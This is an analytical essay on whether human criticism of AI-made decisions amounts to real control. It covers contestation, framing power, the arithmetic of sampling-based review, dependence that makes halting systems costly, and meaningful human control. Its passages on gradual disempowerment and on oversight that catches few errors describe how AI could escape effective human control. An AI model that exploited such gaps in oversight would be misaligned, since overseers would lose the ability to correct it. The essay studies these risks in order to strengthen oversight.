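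Economic theory gives a reason to think that good critique may not long outlast the loss of authority. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an organisation that can let either a person or an AI decide. The AI's choices may match the organisation's aims better, but the person has to make an effort to learn what each option is worth. An organisation that wants this effort is more likely to give the person the final say, and even to invest less in making the AI reliable. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real workplaces. If it holds there, people who lose the power to decide will also stop looking closely at the options.

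### When criticism counts as contestation

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people control power when they can contest it effectively. By this standard, a complaint that could never change anything does not count as contestation. People who lose control can therefore still complain, but they cannot contest power effectively.

A challenge is effective if its result depends on the strength of the case, even if it fails. People who lose an appeal have still contested the decision if they would have won with a better case. The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure for the same reason as the override rate, since a body that reverses refusals at random can have the same success rate as a careful one.

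It also matters what people can contest. For years, Australians could effectively contest a single Robodebt but not the rule that produced it.

Pettit's account weakens the claim that people could lose control while keeping everything valuable about critique. But it does not make losing control less likely, and the people affected may not notice the loss. A company can politely acknowledge every complaint, publish a yearly summary and change nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly distinguish answerability, which a record of who decided provides, from accountability, which requires that the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction.

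### Judging only the options on the list

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished between formal and real authority. As *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) summarises it, formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority belongs to whoever has the knowledge and practical ability to influence the outcome. If a director signs whatever an assistant proposes because only the assistant knows the details, the director has formal authority but the assistant has much of the real authority.

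The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a related kind of power in 1962, arguing that powerful people can keep an issue off the agenda so that nobody votes on it. Steven Lukes added in 1974 that power can also shape what people want, so that they never think of raising the issue.

Together, these ideas support an argument about AI that selects or ranks options:

1. A critic who sees only the options a system presents can compare them, but can't judge the ones it left out or the standard it used to choose.
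2. AI systems increasingly choose the options and apply the standard.
3. Such a critic can find every fault in the options on the list and still have little control over the decision.

*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) describes a firm that trains software on its past hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". A recruiter reviews the software's shortlist and may override it. She can object that a candidate lacks experience, but she has never considered whether the firm's old records are a good guide to merit. Walton calls what is missing *authorship*: exercising judgement over the standard behind a decision and being answerable for it.

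*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes how such standards replace broader ideas before anyone makes a final decision. For example, a person's need becomes a predicted cost, and merit becomes a score. *Does the human still make the decision?*, by benjosaur, a blogger who builds software in government, describes the same process in public consultations, where AI can sort thousands of responses into themes. More than one set of themes may be defensible, and each could lead ministers to consider different policies. *AI Power at Tempo* (2026) also covers what happens by default when nobody makes a formal decision.

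*AI as Strategist* presents a mathematical model in which AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is stronger. The model assumes that AI is better in fields with plenty of data and less credible where decisions depend on judgement. If the model is right, an organisation chart will reveal least about AI's influence where people find its analysis most convincing.

One reply is that people chose the standard. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no interest of its own in gaining authority, so the gap between formal authority and actual control moves to whoever designs and configures the agent. This may not hold for every future agent, but it fits the hiring software well. A critic of the shortlist can ask who decided what "high performer" means. Walton worries that nobody may have decided, because the engineers used the records they had and the managers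 assumed the engineers had thought about it.

Another reply is that people have always worked with options that others selected. Application forms, textbooks and human assistants all leave things out. The important difference is whether critics can look beyond the options they are given. The recruiter could read 20 applications chosen at random from those the software rejected. If several are as strong as the shortlisted ones, she has found a fault in the software's selection. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) includes this in its test of real approval, which requires that the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate a recommendation.

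This remedy works less well against the kind of power Lukes described. If the recruiter learned what a good candidate looks like from years of the software's shortlists, the rejected applications may look weak to her too. The analysts who worked with an AI agent whose opinions were randomly assigned were all trained in statistics, yet they made many decisions without taking a position or asking about the alternatives.

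The influence of a selection is also hard to prove from one case. As benjosaur points out, different officials would sort consultation responses differently, so a changed outcome does not by itself show that people have lost control. Showing that would require comparing the range of conclusions officials reach with and without the AI.

### One error in a hundred

If reviewers examine a random share *r* of an AI system's decisions and catch a share *d* of the errors in them, they correct *r* × *d* of all errors. A bank that reviews 2% of its decisions and catches half the errors in them corrects 1% of all errors.

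Suppose the bank makes a million decisions a year and 10,000 are wrong. Its staff review 20,000 decisions, which contain about 200 errors, and correct 100 of them, leaving 9,900 errors uncorrected. Even if they caught every error in that sample, they would correct only about 200. If the number of decisions doubles but the number of reviewers does not, the share of errors they correct falls from 1% to 0.5%.

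The premises of the volume argument are that AI increases the number of decisions faster than organisations add reviewers, and that errors outside the reviewed sample go uncorrected. The conclusion is that critique can remain as good as ever while the share of errors it removes approaches zero. Chin and colleagues explain this with the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's principle that a system needs enough capacity to counter the disturbances it faces. For example, a thermostat that reads the temperature accurately but only once a year can't keep a room at a steady temperature.

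AI can also overwhelm people without controlling anything. Chin and colleagues mention courts receiving AI-generated fake evidence and journals receiving fake papers. According to *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), AI can change how much reaches decision-makers and how quickly, and make it easier to produce explanations that only appear complete. These effects could also lower the detection rate. If the bank's reviewers caught a quarter of the errors they saw instead of half, the 1% would fall to 0.5% even if the number of decisions stayed the same.

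The arithmetic is correct, but it treats each error as a separate problem. Suppose 1,000 of the bank's 10,000 errors come from a single fault in how the software reads pay slips. The sample will contain about 20 of these errors, and the reviewers will catch about ten. Ten similar errors may be enough to reveal a pattern. Repairing the software would then prevent all 1,000 errors the next year, ten times as many as the reviewers correct one by one.

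The chance of finding such a fault depends on the number of decisions people review, not the share. If the bank made ten million decisions a year and the fault still affected one in 1,000, reviewers would again find about ten cases in a random sample of 20,000. They could also correct more errors by reviewing riskier decisions. If software could pick out 20,000 decisions containing 40% of the errors, reviewers who caught half of those would correct 20% of all errors instead of 1%.

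Sampling works badly for rare, serious faults. If a fault harms ten people among the million, each case has a 1% chance of being sampled and caught, so reviewers have about a 10% chance of finding even one. Software that picks out risky cases may miss the same faults as the system it monitors. And finding the ten pay-slip errors prevents nothing if the software's owner ignores the report and reviewers lack the authority to require a fix.

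### When nobody can afford to stop

The dependence argument applies even if critics are right, the responsible people agree with them and the off switch works. In a 2025 paper on *gradual disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose influence through many small changes, without any AI seizing power. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, the economy, culture and states could each stop serving human preferences because of the incentives within them. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

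Applied to a power to stop, the argument has four steps:

1. Organisations that hand work to AI tend to lose the staff, skills and alternatives they would need to manage without it.
2. Competition puts those that pay to keep a fallback at a disadvantage.
3. After a while, halting a faulty system does more immediate harm than leaving it on.
4. People with the authority to stop it will then decide not to, however convincing the criticism.

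Suppose a benefits office uses AI to process 10,000 claims a day and wrongly refuses 200 of them. It has kept enough staff to process 1,000 claims a day by hand, and training more would take a year. If the director halts the system, 9,000 people a day will have to wait for a decision. The director may accept everything critics have written about the wrongful refusals and still leave the system on.

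Some small-scale evidence supports the first step. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites research in which auditors who had mainly worked with decision-support software were less able to do audit tasks than others with similar experience. It also cites a study in which students reviewed each other's work with AI help, and their comments became shorter and more generic when researchers removed that help. The study did not look at long-term effects, so it is evidence that the students relied on the help, not that they had lost a skill.

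Such findings fall far short of showing that a society cannot change course. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that a study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles, but it describes the wider loss of human influence as a possibility rather than a measured outcome.

Money can create dependence too. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. They conclude that investors who have bet on speed will not let the companies slow down. Yet OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days that September, which is evidence against the strongest version of their claim, although an 11-day pause costs far less than a year-long one.

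Sienicki and Sienicki reply in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss of control is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it, and each step towards that point needs its own evidence. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) likewise emphasise institutions and people's ability to adapt.

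The director of the benefits office has options besides leaving the system on or turning it off. If the AI refuses 1,000 claims a day, the remaining staff can check every refusal and leave the approvals to the software. The office could also split its claims between two suppliers, so that halting one system would not stop all its work. Countries cannot do without electricity for a month either, but they still control power companies by setting rules, replacing managers and building other sources of supply.

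These replies are strong for a single office whose leaders want to keep a fallback. They are weaker if every supplier uses the same AI model, or if competitors without a fallback can offer much lower prices. An institution would then have to require everyone to keep a fallback, which it could do only if it did not itself depend on the same systems.

### Control without constant intervention

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that a system is under *meaningful human control* if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons (*tracking*) and if what it does can be traced to a person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it (*tracing*). This standard does not require a person to step in all the time.

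A car's airbag can meet both conditions. It inflates much faster than anyone could approve it, but it responds to a serious crash and not to a pothole, as people want, and its engineers can answer for how it works. By the same standard, a bank could leave most of its lending decisions unreviewed as long as its software refused people for reasons the bank could defend. Someone would still have to check those reasons and change the software if the bank couldn't defend them. Under this standard, people therefore intervene in the design of the system rather than in single decisions, and critique can be very useful there.

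Walton objects that meaningful human control ensures only that someone can trace an outcome to a person, who may never have thought about the standard behind it. This is a fair criticism of a firm that thinks naming a recruiter as responsible is enough, but it is less fair to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. A ranking based on an unexamined idea of a "high performer" may well fail their tracking condition, because it responds to patterns in old records instead of to the firm's reasons for hiring people.

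A related reply is that people already defer to human experts they cannot check. Patients can't assess a surgeon's technique, but few people would say patients lose control of their lives by agreeing to an operation. Buijsman and colleagues accept that depending on technology for one task can increase a person's autonomy in pursuing larger goals. A programmer who gets worse at writing code unaided may still produce better software with an AI assistant. Buijsman and colleagues are more concerned about people losing autonomy in making decisions or forming their own values.

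They also point out that AI gives people fewer signs of failure than other tools do. Radiologists learn to notice when a patient breathes during an MRI scan, and they pause the scan because the image will be inaccurate. AI systems usually give no such warnings, so people often can't tell when to stop relying on them.

Surgeons can be confidently wrong too, and patients may not notice. It is reasonable to trust them partly because patients can get a second opinion, licensing bodies can remove bad surgeons and courts can order compensation. A second opinion is much less useful if it comes from the same AI model. The comparison with experts therefore supports deferring to AI where similar protections exist, so whether deference is reasonable depends on the institutions around a system as well as on how often it is right.

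### The operator and the person decided about

Most research on oversight examines whether the person using the system, such as a judge, doctor or recruiter, has control. Ji argues that it matters more whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and help reshape it.

Giving more control to either the decision-maker or the person affected does not necessarily give more to the other. A loan officer may have all the information, time and authority needed to overrule an AI, while the applicant has no way to reply. If the officer is prejudiced, more freedom to overrule the AI could make the applicant's position worse. Conversely, an applicant may be better off with a fully automated refusal and a fast, independent appeal than with a careful officer whose decision is final. Pettit's account supports the option with an appeal, because it concerns whether people can contest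 the power that others hold over them.

Appeals and explanations have limits too. A bank may tell an applicant that repaying £2,000 of debt would reverse a refusal. That helps the applicant meet the bank's standard but not challenge it. Ji also considers longer-term choices. A student may choose computer science because AI makes the training look valuable, while AI is also automating simple programming tasks and increasing competition for junior jobs. An appeal can't help the student, because no institution has refused them anything.

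People affected by a decision can't have complete control over it either. Otherwise, every loan applicant would be approved and every defendant released on bail. But they can reasonably expect that a sound objection will change the result, and that they or their representatives will have some say over the rules. The operator needs different powers, such as the ability to correct a wrong output before it does harm. An organisation's report that "a human is in control" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which human and what they control.

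### What observations would count

Accurate criticism that has no effect would fit all five arguments, so finding it would not help decide between them. More useful evidence would come from what happens after the criticism, or from changing one condition and keeping the others the same.

| Argument | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop | Accurate reports of faults reach nobody who can act, or reach them after the harm | Reports regularly lead to timely repairs, including repairs to the method and not only to single cases |
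| Authority | Warnings change decisions only where someone has the power to order a stop | Critics without that power get harmful decisions changed in time about as often |
| Framing | Reviewers choose differently when they also see a random sample of what the system left out | They make the same choices with the wider set |
| Volume | As decisions multiply, the same faults keep recurring and the error rate does not fall | The same number of reviewers finds faults whose repair lowers the error rate for all decisions |
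| Dependence | People who accept that a system does more harm than good leave it on because they have no workable alternative | Organisations halt or replace systems they rely on and keep essential services running |

An organisation could test the framing argument within a week by giving some of its recruiters extra applications. Testing the volume argument requires several years of error rates measured on random samples, because reviewers who look only at suspicious cases can't tell whether the whole system is improving.

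The dependence argument is the hardest to test because its most serious version concerns a loss that whole societies could not reverse, so proof would come too late. But dependence should become visible earlier, in how long an organisation can do its essential work without AI. If a hospital could manage for two weeks in one drill but only two days in another three years later, its power to stop the system would have weakened, even if nobody had changed the rules or tried to turn it off.
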